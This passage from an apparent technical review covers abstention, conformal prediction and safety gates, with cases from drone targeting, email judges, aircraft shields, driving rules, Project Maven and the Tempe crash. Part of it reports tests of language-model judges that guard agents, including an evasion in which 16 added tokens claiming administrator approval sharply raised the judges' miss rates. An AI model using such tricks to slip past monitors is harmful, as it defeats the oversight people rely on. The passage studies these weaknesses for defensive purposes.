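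In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) tested whether a model's confidence falls when it has less evidence. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, answered 300 multiple-choice questions about videos and stated its confidence in each answer. Its median stated confidence was 0.9 whether it saw up to 18 frames of each video or only six. Confidence calculated from the model's token probabilities was similarly insensitive to the number of frames.

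Ortiz concludes that the model can't detect when it lacks evidence, but the results only partly support this. With the full set of frames, the model answered 63.7% of questions at one threshold and got 9.4% of those wrong, compared with 23.6% when it answered almost every question. With six frames, it answered 53.7% at the same threshold, and the error rate was still about 9%. The model therefore abstained often enough to keep the error rate steady with fewer frames. The unchanged median could also mean that six frames were enough for many questions.

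Abstention can also be abused. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, shows that someone can manipulate a model's uncertainty to hide errors or deny people a service while the model's overall accuracy stays high. For instance, a lender could artificially lower its model's confidence in predictions about applicants it would rather not serve. The proposed defence includes auditing the model's calibration.

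### What to do after an abstention

Blocking is the simplest response, and it needs no further information. Its price is every legitimate action among the referred cases.

When there is time, gathering more evidence can be better than abstaining. The ethical governor lets a drone manoeuvre for a closer look at an uncertain target. Similarly, XACML decision software can list the facts it lacks, and the requester can try again with those facts added. The software is not allowed to ask for a fact the requester has already supplied, which prevents an endless exchange. In Ortiz's test, the extra frames let the model answer ten more of every hundred questions at about the same error rate.

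Repeated attempts are dangerous if the gate accepts the first favourable reading. If perception wrongly accepts 2% of the targets it should reject, and the drone looks five times with independent errors, the chance of at least one wrong acceptance is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. The gate should combine all the readings instead of stopping at the first one that permits the strike.

A second classifier is quick and inexpensive to run, but it may fail on the same cases as the first. In Yang's tests, a second language-model judge missed about half of the cases the first had missed, while the text-matching rules missed about one in eight. A different kind of check is therefore probably a better second opinion, at least when nobody is trying to evade it.

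### How much work people would have to do

Asking a person is practical only if the number of cases is manageable. The daily load is

`hours = actions × share where the fact matters × abstention rate × minutes per case / 60`

Suppose a company's assistants draft 50,000 emails a day, the judge abstains on 15% of them, and each review takes a minute. Reviewing every abstention would take 125 hours, or about 21 people if each reviews for six hours. But the judge's answer matters only for unapproved recipients. If they receive a tenth of the mail, and the judge abstains on it at the same rate, the reviews take 12.5 hours, or about two people. Three-valued logic avoids the unnecessary reviews automatically, because the rule's result is already settled for approved recipients.

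The review load can also jump without warning. In the worst result from the network-security tests described earlier, a system moved to new data passed 95.7% of cases to a person. At that rate, the two reviewers would face about 80 hours of work a day, so they would have to rush or let emails wait. An alarm on the abstention rate is easy to build and needs no labels, but it won't detect a classifier that has started making errors with high confidence.

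### How well people decide the referred cases

Neither coverage nor selective risk measures what happens to the cases a classifier declines. Rabanser and Papernot, Heng and Soh, Ortiz, and *ShiftGuard* all score the classifier's answers, not the decisions of the people who receive the declined cases. A gate's designer therefore needs to know how those cases are decided, as well as the selective risk.

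In the *ShiftGuard* example, the classifier would have been wrong on 35% of the photographs it declined to classify. If reviewers got 5% of these wrong, they would add about 76 errors to the 174 the classifier made on the rest, and the overall error rate would fall from 7.1% to 2.5%. If they got 20% wrong, the overall rate would be 4.8%. If they got 35% wrong, it would not improve.

Some indirect evidence suggests that people will often disagree about referred cases. The annotator who relabelled some of Yang's cases disagreed with the original label on 14% of them, and referred cases are likely to be harder than average. On a message that splits reviewers 60 to 40, two reviewers chosen at random will disagree 48% of the time. Adding reviewers to such cases mostly measures the disagreement, and a clearer definition of personal data would probably help more.

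Reviewers also need information that the classifier lacked. A reviewer who sees the same blurred image as the drone may do no better than its classifier, while one who can phone a unit on the ground might. A designer can measure reviewers' accuracy by mixing in cases with known answers, which should be as difficult as the real ones because accuracy on easy cases would be misleading.

### When blocking is also dangerous

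Deny-biased enforcement depends on inaction being safe. It is often safe to withhold a drone strike or an email, but a moving car has no neutral action, because braking suddenly for an uncertain obstacle can cause a rear-end collision.

The same problem occurs in a hospital. Suppose a rule permits access to a patient's record only if the person requesting it is treating that patient, and a classifier estimates the probability of this at 0.7. Suppose also that a privacy breach does 10 units of harm. Wrongly refusing a treating doctor does 1 unit of harm on an ordinary day and 100 in an emergency. Referring the request to a person does 0.2 units of harm on an ordinary day, but 30 in an emergency because of the delay.

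| Response | Expected cost, ordinary day | Expected cost, emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Permit | 0.3 × 10 = 3 | 0.3 × 10 = 3 |
| Block | 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 | 0.7 × 100 = 70 |
| Ask a person | 0.2 | 30 |

For the same classifier score, the gate should refer the decision to a person on an ordinary day and open the record in an emergency. The weights assigned to the possible outcomes are invented, and people will dispute them, but always blocking also implies a set of unstated weights.

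XACML's permit-biased enforcement suits the emergency, provided someone checks the access afterwards. Engineers have to build that check separately. XACML can attach duties to a decision, such as recording who opened a file, but it attaches none to an Indeterminate result. A partial action, such as showing the doctor only the patient's allergies and current medicines, may be better still. It would reduce the harm from a wrongful permission and prevent most of the harm from a wrongful block.

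## Guarantees from sets of possible facts

A classifier that abstains only on middling scores still passes its confident mistakes to the rules. *Conformal prediction* outputs a set of possible answers, using labelled cases to size the set so that it contains the true answer at a chosen rate, such as 95% of the time. The gate then permits an action only if the rules allow it for every answer in the set, so a classifier error can cause a wrongful permission only when the set omits the true answer. The method works even with badly calibrated scores, but its guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the labelled ones.

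### Split conformal prediction

The simplest version, split conformal prediction, needs labelled cases that the classifier did not train on. Suppose a drone's classifier sorts buildings into hospitals, schools, warehouses and houses. Engineers have 19 labelled photographs and want the set of possible types to contain the right one 90% of the time, so the permitted error rate α is 0.1.

1. For each photograph, they compute a *nonconformity score*, which is higher when the classifier did worse. Here it is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct type.
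2. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With n = 19 this is 20 × 0.9, or the 18th score. Suppose it is 0.85.
3. For a new photograph, they keep every type whose nonconformity score would be at most 0.85, which means every type with a probability of at least 0.15.

If the classifier gives a new building 0.55 for warehouse, 0.30 for hospital, 0.10 for school and 0.05 for house, the set is {warehouse, hospital}. A gate that uses the set blocks the strike because the set includes hospital, whereas a gate that used only the most likely type would treat the building as a warehouse.

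The 90% comes from counting ranks. If the new photograph is no different in kind from the other 19, its nonconformity score is equally likely to have any of the 20 ranks. It exceeds the cutoff only if it ranks in the top two, and the chance of that is 2 in 20, or 10%.

Statisticians call the necessary condition *exchangeability*. It means that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely, which is true if they are all independent draws from one population. A case can be a robot's whole trajectory instead of a single image. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) assumes that such trajectories are exchangeable, and uses the method to limit how often a shield accepts a movement that causes a spill.

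Conformal prediction deals with overconfidence by enlarging the sets. Suppose a target classifier always gives 0.99 to either "true" or "false" and is right 80% of the time. The correct answer has a nonconformity score of 0.01 in 80% of cases and 0.99 in the rest. With plenty of calibration cases and α = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.99, so every set contains both answers and the gate must treat every target as unknown. This prevents the wrongful permissions that ordinary abstention would allow, but it makes the classifier useless, because its scores don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

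### A guarantee about averages

The chosen rate is guaranteed only as an average over cases. Suppose nine photographs in ten are clear and one is foggy. Sets that always contain the right answer for clear photographs and never contain it for foggy ones would meet a 90% target exactly.

Rare facts cause a similar problem. Suppose 5% of proposed strikes are near a protected site. A detector that always outputs the set {no site} is right in 95% of cases and misses every site. Engineers can prevent this by calibrating only on cases with a site nearby. The set will then include "site" in at least 95% of such cases, on average.

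The error rate among the sets a gate acts on can also be higher than the target, because a set that contains both "true" and "false" can't be wrong. If 80% of sets contain both and the overall error rate is 10%, half of the remaining sets, which give a single answer, are wrong.

The guarantee also averages over calibration samples. With 19 calibration cases and a 90% target, about one sample in twelve produces a cutoff whose sets contain the true answer less than 80% of the time. With 1,000 cases, the share of sets containing the true answer usually stays within two percentage points of 90%.

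### The conformal shield

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) describes a gate built on this principle for an aircraft that uses a camera to taxi along a centreline. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position and heading, and a shield limits how it may steer.

They begin with a shield that assumes perfect perception. For each state s and action a, software calculates σ(s, a), the probability of leaving the taxiway within a fixed number of steps if the aircraft takes action a and then steers as safely as possible. The shield allows the action if this risk is within a limit λ:

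`σ(s, a) ≤ λ`

Conformal prediction replaces the network's single estimate with a set of possible states. The conformal shield allows an action only if the original shield allows it in every state in the set.

Suppose the aircraft is pointing straight ahead, but it could be either slightly left of the centreline or at the far left of the taxiway. Turning left from the far left would take it off the edge, so the shield rules out a left turn. If it could instead be either at the far left and heading left, or at the far right and heading right, it would need to turn right in one state and left in the other, so the shield allows no action. Scarbro and colleagues call this a *stuck state*. A real aircraft could stop, take another picture or hand over to a person, but their design doesn't cover that choice.

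They tested the shield with a simulated wheeled robot in place of the aircraft. The perception network had to identify the robot's state from 15 possible combinations of five positions and three headings. In the model, the robot carried out each steering command correctly 90% of the time. They used 825 of 5,500 simulated camera images for calibration. The tests covered sets with target rates of 95%, 99% and 99.5%, risk limits λ of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and journeys of up to 30 steps. The baseline was a shield that treated the network's single estimate as correct.

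The conformal shield generally reduced the chance of leaving the taxiway. With 95% sets, the robot also completed more journeys than under the baseline. With 99% and 99.5% sets it completed fewer, because the larger sets often left no permitted action. Part of the reduction in failures at those levels came from the robot stopping before it could leave the taxiway.

### How the risk grows with each step

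Even perfect perception does not make a shielded journey safe if it is long. Scarbro and colleagues prove that, if the agent starts in a safe state and never gets stuck, its probability of reaching an unsafe state within n steps is at most

`1 − (1 − λ)^n`

With λ = 0.01, the bound is 1% for one step but about 63% for 100 steps. At the strictest limit in the taxiing tests, λ = 0.1, it is 96% for 30 steps. The true risk may be much lower, because the bound assumes the agent takes the maximum permitted risk at every step. But no better general bound exists, since Scarbro and colleagues give a simple system whose risk equals this one.

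Stuck states can also occur with perfect perception. Suppose the shield checks five steps beyond each action, and an action makes a crash unavoidable on the sixth. The shield allows the action because the crash is outside its range. One step later, the crash is within range whatever the agent does, so the shield allows nothing. Earlier shields avoided this by comparing each action with the safest one available, but the safest action might itself be very dangerous.

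### Why the agent's own behaviour matters

The 63% figure assumes perfect perception, so it does not apply to the conformal shield. Scarbro and colleagues wanted to prove at least that each permitted action is probably within the risk limit, but they left that proof to future work. The proof is difficult because the shield changes where the agent goes, so the states the agent meets in use differ from those in the calibration data.

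Suppose the sets contain the true state 99% of the time near the centreline and 79% of the time near the edge. If 80% of the calibration images come from near the centreline, the average is 95%. If the controller then spends half its time near the edge, the average falls to 89%, even though the camera and the network haven't changed. One possible remedy is to run the shielded agent in simulation, recalibrate on the states it visits, and repeat. However, each recalibration changes the shield, which in turn changes the agent's route.

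*Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) describes a robot safety filter with the same limitation, since its guarantee assumes that the data do not depend on the agent's actions. The paper suggests switching to a more conservative filter whenever the robot's inferences are unreliable.

Scarbro and Mangal, two of the conformal shield's designers, later proposed a different solution in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026). They estimate perception's error rates separately for each true state. When a new route changes how often the agent visits the edge, perception is still just as likely to misread the edge on each visit. Their shield puts a confidence interval around each error rate and tracks every probability distribution over states that fits the intervals and the readings so far. It permits an action only if every one of these distributions gives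 the action at least a chosen probability of being acceptable.

This removes the dependence on the agent's route, but engineers need labelled images from every state, including rare ones. A change in lighting could still push the error rates outside their intervals. Only the slower of the two versions has a proof, and it was too slow for the largest of the four test systems.

### PURSS and safe following distances

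Research on automated driving had already used sets of possible facts. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules from Mobileye and Intel, includes a minimum gap to the car in front. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, gives the formula, which applies when the result is positive:

`gap = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² / (2 × b_r) − v_f² / (2 × b_f)`

The rear car has speed v<sub>r</sub>, reaction time ρ, maximum acceleration a and comfortable braking rate b<sub>r</sub>. The front car has speed v<sub>f</sub> and maximum braking rate b<sub>f</sub>. The gap is the distance the rear car needs to react and stop, minus the distance the front car covers in an emergency stop. With Hasuo's example values (ρ = 0.3 s, a = 2 m/s², b<sub>r</sub> = 4 m/s² and b<sub>f</sub> = 8 m/s²) and both cars at 30 m/s, the gap is about 70 metres.

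The formula treats both speeds as exact. *PURSS* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2020) replaces each perceived value with a range and requires the action to be safe for every value in it. In the paper's example, the front car's perceived speed is 30 m/s with a standard deviation of 1 m/s, so the 95% range is 28 to 32 m/s. The rule must use the lowest speed, 28 m/s, which increases the required gap to about 77 metres.

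PURSS takes its ranges from the uncertainty that the perception system reports, which works only if that uncertainty is calibrated. If the standard deviation is really 2, the range of 28 to 32 contains the true speed only 68% of the time. Conformal prediction could correct the range using labelled data. Neither PURSS nor conformal prediction helps when the perception system fails to detect a car, unless the set includes the possibility of an undetected car. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) treats uncertainty about whether an object exists as separate from uncertainty about its class or speed.

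The required error rates are also extremely low. Czarnecki's talk *Uncertainty-Centric Safety Assurance of ML-Based Perception for Automated Driving*, from around 2019, set a limit of one in a billion for errors about whether something is blocking the lane. It set a looser limit of one in 10,000 for telling a moving vehicle from a stationary obstacle, because a car that is unsure can stop. Conformal prediction would need about a billion labelled cases to support the stricter limit. Czarnecki concluded that engineers could not assure machine learning to the level needed for collision avoidance, and suggested using it to reduce risk further ahead.

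### GUARDIAN and verified bounds

*GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) calculates the set of possible states by mathematical proof instead of statistics. It also steers a simulated aircraft by camera, but assumes an attacker who can change each pixel value by at most ε. Verification software computes the lowest and highest position and heading that the network could output for any image within that limit. GUARDIAN widens these ranges by the network's maximum error on unaltered images, which gives a box that must contain the true state.

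The filter keeps the autopilot's command if it is safe for every state in the box, even under the worst disturbance the designers allow for. Otherwise, it issues the command whose worst-case outcome is best. The filter therefore always has a command to give, whereas the conformal shield may have none.

In one simulation, an attack with ε = 0.021 drove an unprotected aircraft off the runway. With GUARDIAN, the aircraft stayed on the runway, as did all 100,000 simulated paths consistent with the altered images. For about three metres of the run, the box extended beyond the runway's edge, and the filter commanded a full right turn. This turn would have moved the aircraft towards safety from any state it could really have been in. Each decision took about 0.03 seconds.

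GUARDIAN's guarantee involves no probability and does not require exchangeability, but it holds only if the attacker's changes stay within ε and the network's error never exceeds an assumed maximum on any image. Engineers can only estimate that maximum by testing. Fog could break either condition. The proof also requires that one direction of steering be safer for all the risky states in the box, and the advance computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The method would be hard to apply to the email rule, because a sender can change nearly every word of a message without changing what it reveals.

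### Calibrating a gate with few violations

Conformal calibration can also set a threshold for a language-model judge, but it needs enough known violations. Ray tried it on the 23 judges and 132 instructions described earlier, 35 of which were an attacker's goals. In each of 500 random splits, half of the cases set the threshold and the other half tested it. The threshold was meant to keep the average miss rate on a single action at or below a target δ. An agent that takes many steps would need a stricter target.

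When the target was to miss at most 5% of attacks, all 23 judges got thresholds that blocked everything. At a 10% target, one judge, Google's Gemma 2 9B, missed 1.0% of the attacks but wrongly blocked 78% of the ordinary tasks. At 20%, it missed 13.8% of the attacks, but the statistical upper limit was 26.4%, so the test could not confirm that it had met the target.

The sample size explains most of this. If m of the n violations in the calibration half score below a threshold, the method accepts that threshold only if

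`(m + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ δ`

The added 1 allows for the next violation being missed. Half of 35 is 17 or 18, so even a threshold that misses nothing in the calibration half gives 1/18 or 1/19, which is 5.6% or 5.3%. Both exceed 5%, so meeting a 5% limit requires blocking everything. With a 10% limit, the threshold can't miss any calibration violations, so it has to be as low as the lowest attack score. With a 20% limit, it can miss two.

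| Target miss rate | Violations needed to avoid blocking everything | Violations needed to allow one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 19 |
| 5% | 19 | 39 |
| 1% | 99 | 199 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 1,999 |

These numbers are lower than the 299 cases that an earlier method needed for a 1% limit. That method gives 95% confidence in the particular threshold an engineer chose, while the conformal guarantee holds on average over the samples the engineer might have drawn.

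More violations would make a 5% target possible, but a threshold low enough to catch 95% of attacks could still flag many harmless instructions.

### ConformalGuard and coarse scores

Bista and colleagues calibrated ConformalGuard on 2,000 legitimate emails, so it limits false alarms, not misses. For each new email it calculates

`p = (1 + number of calibration emails that score at least as high) / (n + 1)`

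If 15 of the 2,000 legitimate emails score at least as high as a new one, p is 16/2,001, or 0.8%. Flagging every email with p at or below 1% gives a false-alarm rate of at most 1% on average, if legitimate emails are exchangeable. ConformalGuard clears emails with p above 10%, automatically blocks those at 0.5% or below, and sends the ones in between to an analyst or, at lower values, a specialist.

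The safety margin lowered Claude Sonnet 4's detection rate by about six points, but it lowered the rate for GPT-4o, another older model, from 88.7% to 56.4%. GPT-4o gave only ten different scores across the whole collection, which left few possible thresholds. One threshold produced 0.1% false alarms and the next produced 1.5%, so a 1% target ruled out the second. Temperature scaling doesn't help, because it changes the ten scores without separating emails that share a score. Averaging three varied runs of GPT-4o produced 105 different scores and raised detection to 73.2%, with 0.5% false alarms.

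Coarse scores may also explain why Gemma's miss rate in Ray's test was 1.0% rather than the roughly 5.5% expected from the calculation. If many attacks share the lowest score, a threshold that catches one of them also catches the rest.

### When the data shift

All of these guarantees assume that something stays the same, and a guardrail may need them most when that assumption fails. Bista and colleagues calibrated BERT, a small language model they had trained for the task, on legitimate emails from the company Enron. On legitimate emails from another collection, its false-alarm rate was 2.1% instead of the guaranteed 1%. When they swapped the two collections, GPT-4o's rate was 1.7%. Claude's rate stayed below 1% in both directions.

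Deliberate attacks can do more damage. Ray added 16 tokens to each of the 35 attacks to suggest that an administrator had already approved the action. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, this raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the 11 judges in that test.

Ordinary thresholds also fail under distribution shift, so this failure is not a reason to prefer them to conformal prediction. However, people may trust a conformal threshold more because it comes with a theorem. Several versions of conformal prediction remain valid under some kinds of shift, but each replaces exchangeability with another assumption.

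| Version | How it responds to a shift | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated within one class | Ignores changes in prevalence | Cases within the class still look the same |
| Weighted | Counts calibration cases more if they resemble the new data | Only the mix of inputs has changed, and engineers can estimate how |
| Adaptive | Makes the sets larger after an error and smaller after a success | Somebody learns the true answer soon after each decision |
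| Worst-case | Sets a stricter target in advance | The shift is no larger than a known limit |

Ray and ConformalGuard both calibrate within one class, so a change in prevalence alone doesn't affect their guarantees.

Weighting reduces the amount of information in the calibration data. Suppose 10 of 100 calibration messages come from a clinic, but clinic messages make up half of the new mail. Each clinic message then gets nine times the weight of a non-clinic message, and the 100 messages carry about as much information as 36 equally weighted ones. If the calibration data contain no clinic messages, weighting can't help. Afrin and Shihab had nearly this problem when they moved judges between real tasks.

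An adaptive method changes its working error rate after every case. With a 5% target and a step size of 0.01, it might lower the rate by 0.0095 after an error and raise it by 0.0005 after a correct set. These changes balance when one case in 20 is an error, so the long-run average approaches 5% even if the data keep changing. The method could suit a car that predicts where a cyclist will be in one second, because the cyclist's actual position is soon known. It suits the email rule badly because nobody normally checks the messages that the gate lets through, and on a drone it would correct the rate only after a wrong strike.

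Bista and colleagues note a simple worst-case bound. If the old and new legitimate emails differ by at most ε, the false-alarm rate is at most α + ε. The difference is measured by total variation distance, the largest gap between any event's probabilities in the two populations. An engineer who wants a false-alarm rate of at most 5% and knows that the distance is at most 2% can calibrate to 3%. Ray proves a similar bound for attacks, replacing ε with the largest increase in the miss rate that an attacker could cause. For the eight judges that the 16 added tokens affected, that increase is at least about 20 percentage points, so no stricter target could restore a 5% guarantee.

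Calibrating within one class on a steady supply of fresh labels is probably the most practical choice for a judge of personal data, because it requires neither a model of the shift nor the true answer for every message.

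## Two hard cases: identifying a military target and recognising a pedestrian

Fresh labels are easy to get for a company's email, because someone can read a sample of messages every week. They are much harder to get for military strikes, because often nobody visits the site afterwards to find out who was there. Carmakers have plenty of labels for ordinary traffic, but few for the rare scenes in which people die. In both settings, errors can also occur before a gate compares a score with a threshold.

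### What the law requires before an attack

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives. An object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Whether a target is lawful therefore depends on what people are doing, or how they are using a building, at the time of the attack.

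Article 57 requires those planning an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian, and to call off the attack if it turns out to be. A person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian under Article 50. Article 52 applies the same presumption to an object that normally serves civilians, such as a school, a house or a place of worship, if its use is in doubt. A gate that follows these articles has to treat "unknown" as "not a lawful target".

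The treaty doesn't specify how much doubt is enough. When the United Kingdom ratified it, it declared that the presumption about persons applies only when substantial doubt remains after an assessment, and does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops. The law therefore gives engineers no number to use for the ethical governor's certainty threshold τ.

The United States and Iran have signed but not ratified the treaty, though the basic duty to distinguish binds them as customary law. The US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual* used to say that customary law contained no presumption of civilian status. A July 2023 revision requires commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives, but it doesn't give a numerical threshold either.

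### Can a machine recognise a lawful target?

The governor's designers assumed that machines would eventually be able to. Arkin gives six reasons to expect robots to do better than soldiers:

- A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure.
- Its sensors may eventually observe a battlefield better than people can.
- It has no fear or anger to cloud its judgment.
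- It need not be prone to "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress disregard whatever contradicts their expectations.
- It can combine information from more sources, faster.
- In a mixed team, it could report violations by soldiers.

Only the points about sensors and combining information give a reason to expect more accurate readings than a calm, careful person's. The point about self-protection concerns the threshold τ. A machine that its owners are willing to lose can wait for more certainty than a frightened soldier can, which is a good argument for a high τ. But a high τ protects civilians only if the certainty measure is calibrated.

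Noel Sharkey, a roboticist and a leading critic of autonomous weapons, doubts that better sensors would be enough. In *The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare* (2012), he argues that the law has no definition of a civilian that a programmer could turn into code. Additional Protocol I defines civilians as people who are not combatants, and applying that definition takes common sense and an understanding of other people's intentions.

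Under the International Committee of the Red Cross's 2009 guidance on direct participation in hostilities, a civilian who drives ammunition to a firing position at the front is taking a direct part in the fighting, but one who drives it from a factory to a port is not. A camera could record the same truck, driver and crates in both cases. In *Losing Humanity* (2012), Human Rights Watch imagines a frightened mother running after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier may understand the scene at once, but a machine might register two armed people and a third running towards it.

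Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria* reports that the Pentagon's image-recognition software detected a vehicle carrying a farm labourer and two friends during a 2019 raid in Syria. A ground commander then called in an attack that killed the friends, and the labourer lost his right arm. The software correctly detected a vehicle, but that did not establish whether the people inside were fighters. The public account does not show what the commander relied on to decide that.

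If engineers use "armed man" or "military-type vehicle" as a stand-in for "lawful target", they have defined the predicate wrongly, and a classifier perfectly calibrated for the stand-in could still identify the wrong people. The problem is smaller for warships and tanks, which are usually lawful targets by their nature, though even a tank's crew may be trying to surrender. It is greatest where fighters wear no uniform, as in many recent wars.

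Arkin replies that the right standard is human performance, not perfection. He cites a 2006 US Army survey in which about 10% of soldiers and marines in Iraq reported mistreating noncombatants, which included needlessly damaging property, and 17% agreed that all noncombatants should count as insurgents. He also cites the shooting down of an Iranian airliner by the USS *Vincennes* in 1988 as a likely case of scenario fulfilment.

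The reply sets a fair standard, since a machine that killed fewer civilians than soldiers do in the same circumstances would be an improvement even if it made mistakes. But the survey measured attitudes and misconduct, not how often soldiers who are trying to obey the law misidentify a target. A classifier would have to improve on that error rate to meet the standard.

### How target classifiers perform outside their training conditions

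Public evidence is thin, and none of the results below test combatant status. They concern missiles and vehicles, which are easier.

The most relevant report on calibration is Tucker's (2021) *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate. It Was More Like 25%* in Defense One, which relays a general's account of a US Air Force experiment. The software was trained to find a single surface-to-surface missile viewed at an oblique angle. When it had to find several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right about 25% of the time but about 90% confident. If a guardrail had accepted those detections at a confidence threshold of 0.9, roughly three in four would have been wrong. The general blamed the training data, but the software was also poorly calibrated, and a somewhat higher threshold might not have helped. The account is an anecdote from a talk, with no sample size.

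Academic results look much better, partly because the tests are easier. MSTAR, the standard public collection of radar images of military vehicles, dates from the 1990s. *Target Classification Using the Deep Convolutional Networks for SAR Images* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2016) reports 99.1% accuracy on ten vehicle types when the radar's downward angle was nearly the same in training and testing. When the angles differed by 13 degrees, accuracy was 96.1% on four types, so the error rate was more than four times as high even though there were fewer types to confuse.

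Even the higher figure may overstate how accurate the classifiers would be in the field. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) show in *Discovering and Explaining the Noncausality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* that networks trained on MSTAR rely partly on the ground around the vehicle, which will be different for an enemy's tank. These studies concentrate on accuracy, so the closest systematic evidence on calibration is probably the test of satellite-image encoders described earlier, in which nearly every classifier became badly overconfident under cloud.

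Manson (2024), in Bloomberg's *AI Warfare Is Already Here*, reported a comparison that bears directly on Arkin's standard. Soldiers in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting system, did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. Image recognition has had nearly three years to improve since then, so these figures are weak evidence of what Maven can do now. They show that the US military was using such software while it performed worse than people on an easy predicate.

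Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, also found no evidence that introducing Maven in the field reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures behind that investigation, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), compare the two years before Maven reached Somalia in December 2017 with the two years after.

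| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the larger number of strikes accounts for most of the increase. The rest of the increase is not good evidence against Maven, because the US government had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" shortly before, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. But a system could meet the human-performance standard and still kill more civilians, for example if it halved the error rate per strike and tripled the number of strikes.

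### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed, according to Egypt Independent. In the first 24 hours of the war, the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, which runs on Palantir's software.

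The school had once been part of a military base. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* says a wall separated it from the base and the building had a new use by 2016, and that recent satellite images clearly showed painted walls, play areas and sports fields. The Decoder, relaying a Los Angeles Times report, says an intelligence analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the people choosing targets missed the note and the systems involved did not communicate with each other.

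A routine check could have caught the error. Intelligence officers are supposed to verify old Defense Intelligence Agency data on a target against newer imagery or data, according to the Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* reported that the preliminary inquiry held the United States responsible, but that investigators did not yet fully understand how the outdated data had reached Central Command, which runs US operations in the region.

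The role of AI is disputed. O'Connor notes that press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* say the compound was probably on a target list the military had compiled over decades, and that reviewers would have removed it if anyone had identified it as a school. Outlook India reported in September 2026 that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

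Accounts of the role of Claude, the Anthropic language model embedded in Maven, also differ. The Decoder says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while the Oman Observer says it does not directly create targets. Both could be true if Claude selected or ranked sites already on the list, but no public finding confirms this. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so the cause has not been publicly established. An official quoted by Egypt Independent said the failures went back years and involved several layers.

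Based on what is public, the data were at fault. The building's identification as a naval facility appears to have come from a stored record that had been out of date for about ten years. The definition of a lawful target was not the problem, since nobody argues that a working primary school is one. Calibration and thresholds may have played no part, because no public account establishes that an image classifier ever scored the building.

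Article 52's legal presumption, which applies in cases of doubt and names schools specifically, could not help either, because a planner who reads a definite entry in a database has no doubt. Abstention fails to catch a classifier's confident mistakes for the same reason. The 2019 note would have created doubt if it had been attached to the target.

A targeting system could also treat a record as more doubtful as it ages. If, hypothetically, 1% of military sites changed to civilian use each year, about 10% of the ten-year-old entries that nobody had rechecked would be wrong. A military could estimate the real rate by rechecking a random sample of old entries, and could refuse to treat any entry as a fact once its estimated chance of being wrong passed a limit.

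Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that merely copies existing military tasks can speed up these errors. He added that militaries rarely ask for tools that would prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them.

### How changing labels contributed to the Tempe crash

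A much better documented failure occurred on the night of 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the software's readings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

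| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None yet |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
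| 1.2 | Bicycle | Moving into the car's path |

The sensors detected her in plenty of time for the car to stop. She was still about 50 metres ahead 2.6 seconds before impact, and the car was travelling at about 44 mph, or 20 metres per second. Hard braking at 7 m/s² would have stopped it in about 28 metres, plus some distance while the brakes took hold.

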